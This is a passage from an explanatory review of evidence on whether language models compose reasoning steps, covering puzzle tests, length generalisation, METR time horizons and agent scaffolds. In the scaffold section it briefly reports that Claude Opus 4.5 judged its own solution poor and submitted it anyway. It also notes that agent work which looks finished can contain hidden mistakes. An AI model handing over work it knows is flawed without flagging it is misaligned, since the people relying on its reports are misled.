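In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used this puzzle and three others to test models that reason in writing, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as those with it, or better. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero with or without it. In the Tower of Hanoi,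 the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. As the puzzles approached that size, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. He objected that long solutions don't fit in the permitted output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. He also objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution,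 but every attempt counted as a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Neither change affects the main result. Models were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. The 255-move solution to Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes up about 4% of the output limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain wrong moves near the start of the list, and Shojaee and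 colleagues report that the first error in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Lawsen's result shows that the models could state the rule, but this is weak evidence of composition because the program is a textbook exercise that has surely appeared many times in their training data. The Apple result shows that the same kind of model could not reliably follow the rule for a few hundred moves without running a program. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, which tests whether the student can integrate, not whether software can. The comparison is fair if the question is what the network can do by itself, but it doesn't explain why the network fails.

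#### Whether a collapse shows that the rule is missing

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with nine puzzles and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. They again report sharp drops in performance, often of more than 50%, once a puzzle passes a certain size. They reason that performance should decline gradually if a model is following an algorithm, but abruptly if it is relying on pattern matching.

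This inference is doubtful, because small errors in following a correct method can also produce a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent slips fits poorly on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a list. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism add up as the text gets longer, and that the model gives a wrong answer once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions, it simplifies to

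$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. They tested the general formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, though it failed completely in one.

Suppose a model solves the five-disk Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time. The two formulas then predict very different results for larger puzzles:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with independent slips | Accuracy with accumulating inaccuracies |
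| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 18% | 0.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and near zero with eight. Accuracy fell too steeply for independent slips, but about as steeply as the last column predicts, though that column is an illustration and wasn't fitted to Apple's data. Even independent slips would look like a collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, because each added disk doubles the number of moves.

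One of Apple's observations is harder to explain as noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, even though the shortest solution for 12 disks starts with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for 10. A model applying the rule one move at a time should get about equally far in both, so the size of the puzzle changed what the model did from early on. It may have tried to shorten its working when it expected a long solution, which would be close to Lawsen's explanation, or it may have been recalling familiar solutions instead of applying the rule.

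### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin reported a perfect solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. Their program called the model separately for every move, giving it the solution method, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position.

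The program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct move wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

where $k$ is the required lead. The model's error rate was about one in 1,000. With a lead of one vote, which amounts to taking the first answer, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. A lead of two gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The program also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong and tended to repeat the same mistakes.

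The program kept track of the position, split up the work and corrected the errors, and the researchers supplied the method, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini can carry out a million-step task on its own. But the model did apply the method correctly to an enormous variety of positions, few of which can have been in its training data. In tests on puzzles of different sizes, its error rate per move stayed about the same with more disks. This is decent evidence that it can apply a rule to new cases one step at a time, an ability that Apple's test couldn't isolate.

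Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, and report in *LEAD* that it failed much earlier. The player must swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. With 12 of each colour, this takes 168 moves. Even with the method in the prompt and a vote on every move, OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't reliably solve puzzles of that size. Nearly all of its errors came at a few positions, where it was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors at such positions more likely, because the wrong answer usually wins.

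These errors are stronger evidence than the collapse in Apple's test against the claim that models have the rule. Random slips would be spread over all positions, so a model that is consistently wrong in certain positions is following something that differs from the rule in those positions. Different models failed at different positions, so the positions themselves are probably not unusually hard. However, o4-mini did better on its worst positions when it had to predict eight moves instead of one, presumably because a wrong first move soon leads to a contradiction. Pushkin and Abbé used this effect to extend its range to 13 checkers of each colour. They ran o4-mini at low reasoning effort, so it might have made fewer of these errors with more time.

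Repeating individual steps has worked on other exact tasks too. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a test on MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint and gives a completely different result if a single bit is wrong. A model directed the calculation through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones, and the system repeated basic arithmetic operations to catch errors.

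### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers from scratch so that they would know exactly what the networks had been trained on. The task was to find shortest routes on grid maps with some of the connections blocked. Shortest routes are compositional in a simple way, because a shortest route from A to C that passes through B consists of a shortest route from A to B followed by a shortest route from B to C.

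*Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* tested two kinds of generalisation. The first was to maps on which the networks had never practised finding routes. The paper compares this to someone who has learned to get around New York using the same skill with a map of Paris. The second was to routes longer than any the networks had practised finding. The networks had first trained on random walks through all the maps, so they knew which points were connected, and those walks were longer than any practice route. They had to give each route directly as a list of compass directions, without writing out any working first.

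The networks found over 90% of shortest routes of familiar lengths on new maps, so they had learned something general. On longer routes their accuracy dropped sharply, even on the map they had practised on. To find out why, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two parts of familiar length and tested the parts separately:

| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
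| One part correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both parts correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route correct when both parts are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The network solved 53% of the longest routes. It would have solved about 80% if its only problem were that two parts offer twice as many chances to fail. When it could solve both parts of a route, it failed on the whole route 41% of the time, which is a fairly literal failure to compose.

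Adding routes slightly longer than the test routes to the training data mostly fixed the drop in accuracy. Accuracy on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90% when about 1% of the training examples had lengths such as 32 and 34 steps. Adding routes of 22 and 24 steps gave only small gains, even when they made up 12% of the data, and adding 80-step routes lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning did no better than the best ordinary training. Having the network propose ten routes and keeping the shortest raised accuracy at every length, but accuracy still fell as routes got longer.

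The networks needed only a small number of examples, so developers can fairly easily add longer problems to the training data. But needing them at all weakens the claim that networks learn the rule, because a network that had learned it wouldn't need 32-step examples to find 30-step routes. The result also fits the earlier findings on coverage, since networks handle a new map well but need examples close to the length of the test. However, these were small networks that couldn't plan in writing, which is how current models handle most long problems.

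### What a Transformer can compose in one pass

Written reasoning should matter for mathematical reasons. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another in a single pass.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups 1,000 times. Following the ball takes 1,000 steps in sequence. A team could finish in 10 rounds by combining consecutive swaps in pairs, then combining the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. But longer lists of swaps need more rounds, whereas a Transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is.

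Theorists describe the limit using TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a manageable number of components, including components that check whether most of their inputs are on. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems outside TC⁰ unless its width, roughly the amount of information it handles per token, grows drastically with input length. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that TC⁰ excludes both the cup problem and the problem of deciding whether you can get from one place to another in a city of one-way streets. The paper proves that a Transformer could solve the street problem if its number of layers grew with the logarithm of the input length, which increases very slowly.

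Chain of thought gets around the limit without adding layers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through its layers 1,000 times, and each pass can build on the last. In the cup problem, it can write down where the ball is after every swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that Transformers can solve more kinds of problem as the permitted chain gets longer. Of the four arithmetic problems it tests, three have to be worked out in sequence, and Transformers could represent the correct answers to those three only with a chain of thought. But the chain has to be long enough. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a Transformer still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

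These theorems don't prove that language models can't compose, although they are sometimes cited as proof. They apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. They also don't apply to a model that can write as much as it needs, and they don't explain most observed failures. For example, adding a list of numbers is within TC⁰, so the theorems don't explain why large models fail to add more than six numbers without written reasoning. Those models fall far short of what their architecture allows. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the same gap between what Transformers can express and what they learn, and calls the experimental evidence on length generalisation for reasoning tasks mixed.

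#### How much frontier models do without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) uses 43 benchmarks to measure how much frontier models can do without a chain of thought. It reports a time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes at a 50% success rate. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes. The time horizon of frontier models without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year since 2019, but agents that use written reasoning and tools can complete far longer tasks.

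An earlier measurement by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a similar result for easy mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon was doubling every nine months. The figure is approximate because the human times were Opus 4.5's own estimates for a typical entrant in the AIME competition.

The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to its depth, because a slow task may involve a lot of work that a network can do in parallel. Questions that require several facts in sequence measure depth more directly. To name the capital of the country where the inventor of dynamite was born, for example, you need the inventor, then the country, then the city. Redwood Research tested models on questions like this without letting them write out the intermediate answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-step questions right and 18% of three-step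 ones. When the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300, its scores rose to 60% and 34%. The numbers give the model more positions at which to compute, but they add no layers and no information about the question.

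## What software-agent evaluations show about longer tasks

The Tower of Hanoi repeats one simple operation, whereas most of the work people want from language models combines many different ones. Someone fixing a bug in a large program has to find the relevant files, work out how they affect one another, make a change, run the program, read the error messages and perhaps start again. Models do this kind of work as agents, repeatedly taking an action and using the result to choose the next one.

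Software tasks are probably the best practical evidence about compositional skill, because a computer can usually check whether the parts of a program work together, and researchers can find tasks of almost any length, from a minute to several days. Length alone is weak evidence of this skill, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. METR wants tasks that can't easily be divided into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. An agent that finishes such a task has either got many dependent steps right or noticed and repaired its mistakes.

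These evaluations provide much less evidence about learning, because outsiders can't tell how new the combinations in a task are. The results therefore mainly help show whether compositional learning is "solved" in the sense that models perform reliably.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes at a given success rate. METR reports time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the suite METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks in 79 families. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each consists of written instructions and a program that scores the result.

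METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It typically collects about four human attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task (the square root of 1 × 4).

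The agent then attempts each task six times. Its speed doesn't count, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 16-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and doesn't mean the agent can work unattended for 16 hours.

To turn the results into a single number, METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a - b\log_2(t)$$

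Here $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the human time. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or the log-odds. A larger $a$ means a more capable agent, and $b$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50% the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is $2^{a/b}$.

Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon and $b$ is 0.6. Sixteen hours is four doublings of one hour, so $a$ is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, with time in hours. On a one-hour task the log-odds are 2.4, so the agent succeeds about 92% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings short of the horizon, so the log-odds are 1.2 and the success rate is about 77%. On a 64-hour task the agent still succeeds 23% of the time.

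The same curve gives the task lengths the agent can handle at higher success rates. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 3.2 hours. The 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or less than five minutes. With independent errors, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% shortened the longest manageable task only 69-fold, so Marcus's complaint about the 50% bar is even stronger if this curve is right.

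The five-minute estimate is not very reliable, because it comes from extending a curve to a region where METR has little data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a rate similar to those at 50% and 80%, but the agent in the example would still be far from dependable on a day's work.

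### METR's results in November 2026

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In March 2025 it was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons would grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the old rate and about tenfold at the new one.

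Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On its coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR needed the new tasks because its old suite was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Since May, it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which the models do worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar"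 for models a year ago.

Training is one likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can score each attempt, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Feedback also helps during the task itself. When a program crashes, the agent can use the error to try again, but it gets no such signal when it designs an uninteresting evaluation.

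An evaluation can run perfectly, with all its parts fitting together, and still measure nothing a researcher wants to know, so these weaker results should not be treated as failures of composition. The results do limit how far the 27-hour figure generalises, because much long work outside programming has the same slow, vague feedback. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

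### How precise the horizons are

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the current doubling time. The interval is wide mainly because the suite has too few long tasks. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent often fails, and a strong agent fails few of the short ones.

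The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the human times across the whole suite were expert estimates, used because METR could not get usable timings. An estimate of 12 hours for a task that would really take 20 is too low by about three-quarters of a doubling.

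High-reliability horizons can be noisy too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These imply a slope $b$ of about 0.4, which is so shallow that the model would do relatively well on long tasks and badly on short ones. With a $b$ of 0.6, the 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all models predicts held-out results better than a separate slope for each model on 11 of 12 measures. So part of the difference between 27 and 58 minutes may be sampling noise.

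#### Whether each doubling of task length is equally hard

The curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible function that can be steep at some lengths and flat at others. In their fuller model, each task has its own difficulty, the sum of a part that depends on human time, a part shared with its task family, and a remainder.

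Difficulty was nearly flat for task lengths from 2 to 30 minutes and rose at a roughly steady rate outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The step from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon may also be quite small. These difficulty estimates predict held-out results better than METR's curve does.

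This matters for composition because human time was supposed to be a proxy for the amount of dependent work in a task, and in the flat region it apparently isn't. A 25-minute task may just involve more reading and typing than a 5-minute one, and reading and typing don't slow a language model down much. Over the whole range, though, Nguyen and Fithian find human time a good predictor of difficulty for AI, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

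#### The November 2026 check of human times

METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
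- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. (If two people finish in five hours and two others give up after ten, the task is probably harder than "five hours" suggests.)
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could really be about 4 hours or 23.

It makes sense that the doubling time is more stable. If all the human times were too short by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too short by that factor, and the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same.

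An error that grows with task length would distort the measured growth in time horizons. Such an error could arise if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test and has asked METR for the data to check. If they did, a task that would take a typical engineer 20 hours might be listed in the suite as a 10-hour task, and true horizons would have grown faster than the measured ones.

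### Real work inside companies

METR's graph has become popular well beyond evaluation researchers. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin notes that people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. He criticises the realism of the tasks and the sample of people whose completion times define the scale.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. They have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also says that an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

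On the human sample, METR replies that it hires skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, and that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the code might need much less time. These answers make the scale clearer, but they don't show that four or so attempts per task are enough, and the robustness check suggests that the level of the horizons depends a good deal on which people are chosen.

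The best way to find out how much realism matters is to look at work that someone actually needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks inside the company on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, as these figures from OpenAI and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* show:

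| Kind of work | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

(The rows come from two different breakdowns, so the categories may overlap.)

Watching a training run can take hours, but much of that time is waiting, and each check depends little on the one before. Code for a serving system has to work with many other pieces of software at once. The order of the table is therefore roughly what you would expect if agents find work harder when its parts depend on each other. But agents may also know less about OpenAI's private software than about reading graphs, which would produce the same order, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

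#### How far the company data contradict METR

METR's curve can be used to put OpenAI's figures on a similar scale. If the middles of the ranges are taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart, the October success rates give a $b$ of about 0.46 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with roughly 50 minutes in March. This crude fit to two points implies a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still the same kind of trend.

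The levels differ, however, since 2.2 hours is only a twelfth of 27. Familiarity with the code could explain most of that gap. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the code well, a task that takes them 2.2 hours could take METR's contractors up to 22 hours.

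Context doesn't explain the results at higher reliability so easily. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is already more generous than the company's own, because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. By his estimate, the horizons that forecasters project from METR's data are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, so even a tenfold difference in human speed would leave a large gap.

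Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The two-point fit is consistent with this, giving an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. But both 80% figures depend on extending the line far below the two-hour tasks it is based on. If the pattern is real, agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and Marcus's focus on reliability would be justified even though capabilities are growing quickly.

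A company's own tasks are also an imperfect standard. Employees choose what to give an agent, and they presumably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Failures caused by unclear requests count against the agent unless someone adjusts for them, as Naam tried to. Finally, one company's research is a narrow sample of work.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees. An employer's standard is stricter than an automatic check, because work can run correctly and still need substantial revision. TechRadar reports the same problem at OpenAI, where assignments that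 appear finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

### Ord's constant-hazard reading

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with task length. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Statisticians call such a chance a hazard. If it is constant, success declines exponentially, and an agent has a half-life in the same way as a radioactive element:

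$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail at a rate of about 4.3% per hour, whether it was in the first hour of a task or the thirtieth. This is the independent-error model again, with minutes in place of steps.

The idea gives a reason for the decline and also predicts that the 80% horizon will always be about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Such figures are noisy, so a single model is weak evidence.

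The two curves are easier to tell apart on long tasks. In the table below, the second column uses METR's formula with a 16-hour horizon and a $b$ of 0.6, and the third uses a constant hazard with the same horizon. In the last column, the hazard is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half 64 hours.

| Human time | METR's formula | One half-life of 16 hours | Half-lives of 4 and 64 hours |
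| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 84% | 73% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 6% | 25% |

If every task had the same half-life, success rates would fall much more steeply at the longest task lengths than they do in METR's formula. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, comes close to the formula at every length. A curve of METR's shape is therefore evidence that the hazard differs between tasks, but not that it changes within a task.

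Repeated attempts confirm that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a single hazard applied to all of these tasks, GPT-5 would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on each, so it would have passed all six attempts on only a few per cent of them and failed all six on a similarly small share.

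For about two thirds of these tasks, GPT-5's result depended on which task it was and hardly at all on luck. Ord's model may still describe the remaining third, but it leaves out the most important variable in the whole curve, the differences between tasks.

### What a falling success curve implies about composition

The result for GPT-5 changes what one can infer from agents failing more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent never slips and combines operations perfectly, but never learned 5% of them. If each task uses a random selection of operations, the agent has a 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, chance of knowing every operation in a task that needs 14 different ones. With 28 operations, the chance is 24%. An agent that knows every operation but slips on 5% of its steps has the same success rates.

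On repeated attempts, though, the agent that slips would complete nearly every 14-step task about half the time, while the one with gaps in its knowledge would always complete about half of the tasks and never complete the others. GPT-5's results fell between these two patterns, which suggests that it had both problems.

Neither problem is a failure to compose. A cook who has never learned to poach an egg can't make eggs Benedict, but that is no reason to doubt that he can follow a recipe. The success curve would also fall for an agent that could do every part of a task but couldn't combine them. The fall is therefore consistent with a failure of composition, but it is evidence for one only if something rules out the other explanations.

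Longer tasks also differ in kind from shorter ones. A four-minute task in METR's suite might be to look up a fact, while a task of many hours might be to build or repair a whole system. The longer task requires more specialised knowledge, more planning, and more memory of what the agent has already tried, so a drop in success may not be due to length alone. The grid maps of Tong and colleagues don't have this problem, because a 40-step route differs from a 20-step route only in the number of steps.

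Success on long tasks is easier to interpret. An agent that completes a 20-hour task has produced many parts that work together, with later steps depending on earlier ones. It may have needed many attempts at individual steps, and error messages may have guided it, but it still had to decide what to change after each message. It is hard to see how agents could succeed about half the time on tasks this long if they could combine only two or three familiar pieces at a time. An agent may still have used a shortcut if its training data contained something close to the finished program. Private tasks reduce that risk but don't remove it.

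The tasks that an agent always fails are the best place to look for a failure to compose. Researchers could divide each task into parts, as Tong and colleagues divided long routes in two, and give the agent each part separately. If the agent fails a part, it probably lacks a skill or some knowledge. If it reliably completes every part but never the whole task, even with the same tools and plenty of time, the difficulty is in combining the parts. Researchers would need to divide the tasks carefully, because splitting a debugging task into neat parts already solves much of it for the agent.

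## How scaffold and protocol change the result

The agents that METR and OpenAI evaluate are language models running inside another program, called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold writes the instructions the model receives, runs the commands it issues and controls how much of the output is passed back. A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. This matters for compositional learning because the scaffold can do some of the composing. If an agent splits a long job into parts and joins the results correctly, the success may be due to the model, the people who wrote the scaffold, or both. The protocol, meaning the rules of the evaluation, can also change a score even when the agent stays the same.

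### How scaffolds work

The simplest scaffold is a loop that carries out each action and adds the result to the text, so the model has the whole history when it chooses its next action. METR's version is called ReAct. OpenAI's Codex is similar but has a better tool for editing files and much longer instructions.

Other scaffolds add sub-agents, which are separate calls to a model for part of the work. In METR's Triframe, one call gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. Claude Code's main agent is a simple loop, but it can start sub-agents to search the code or plan the next steps.

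A Recursive Language Model (RLM) keeps long material in a Python session, outside the model's context. The model writes code to search the material, split it and send pieces to fresh language model calls. Suppose a file contains 10,000 customer messages and the user wants to know how many are complaints about deliveries. A ReAct agent that reads the file ends up with all the messages in its context. An RLM can write a short program that sends 100 messages at a time to a fresh call, asks each call to count the delivery complaints and adds up the 100 counts.

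### Comparisons of coding scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether its plainer scaffolds understate what models can do compared with Claude Code and Codex, which companies have put a lot of work into. It found no statistically significant difference on its own task suite. METR recalculated the models' time horizons on many random resamples of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly an exact tie. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better.

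One reason may be that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR tested only two models, and it doubts that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex would more than double the time horizon. The effect could still be sizeable, since a doubling equals 3.6 months of progress at the current rate.

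Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran a larger comparison, testing seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Their main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. They also repeated runs of the same combinations to see how much results vary by chance.

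On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was detectably better than another.

Particular pairs were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B passed 70.1% in OpenCode but 78–79% in the other two scaffolds. Some of its responses hit the per-response length limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement wasn't quite significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

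The effects appear much larger on leaderboards. In the SWE-bench leaderboard entries that *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold is 15.6 percentage points for models that appear with several scaffolds. The median gap between the best and worst model in the same scaffold is 12.0 points. *How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model.

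Different teams submit leaderboard entries at different times, and some of the largest gaps involve old models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, and in one case by 23. Picking the best of many entries also favors lucky ones. Liu and Han's controlled comparison is better evidence about current coding products, but it covers only three.

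#### Results across many benchmarks

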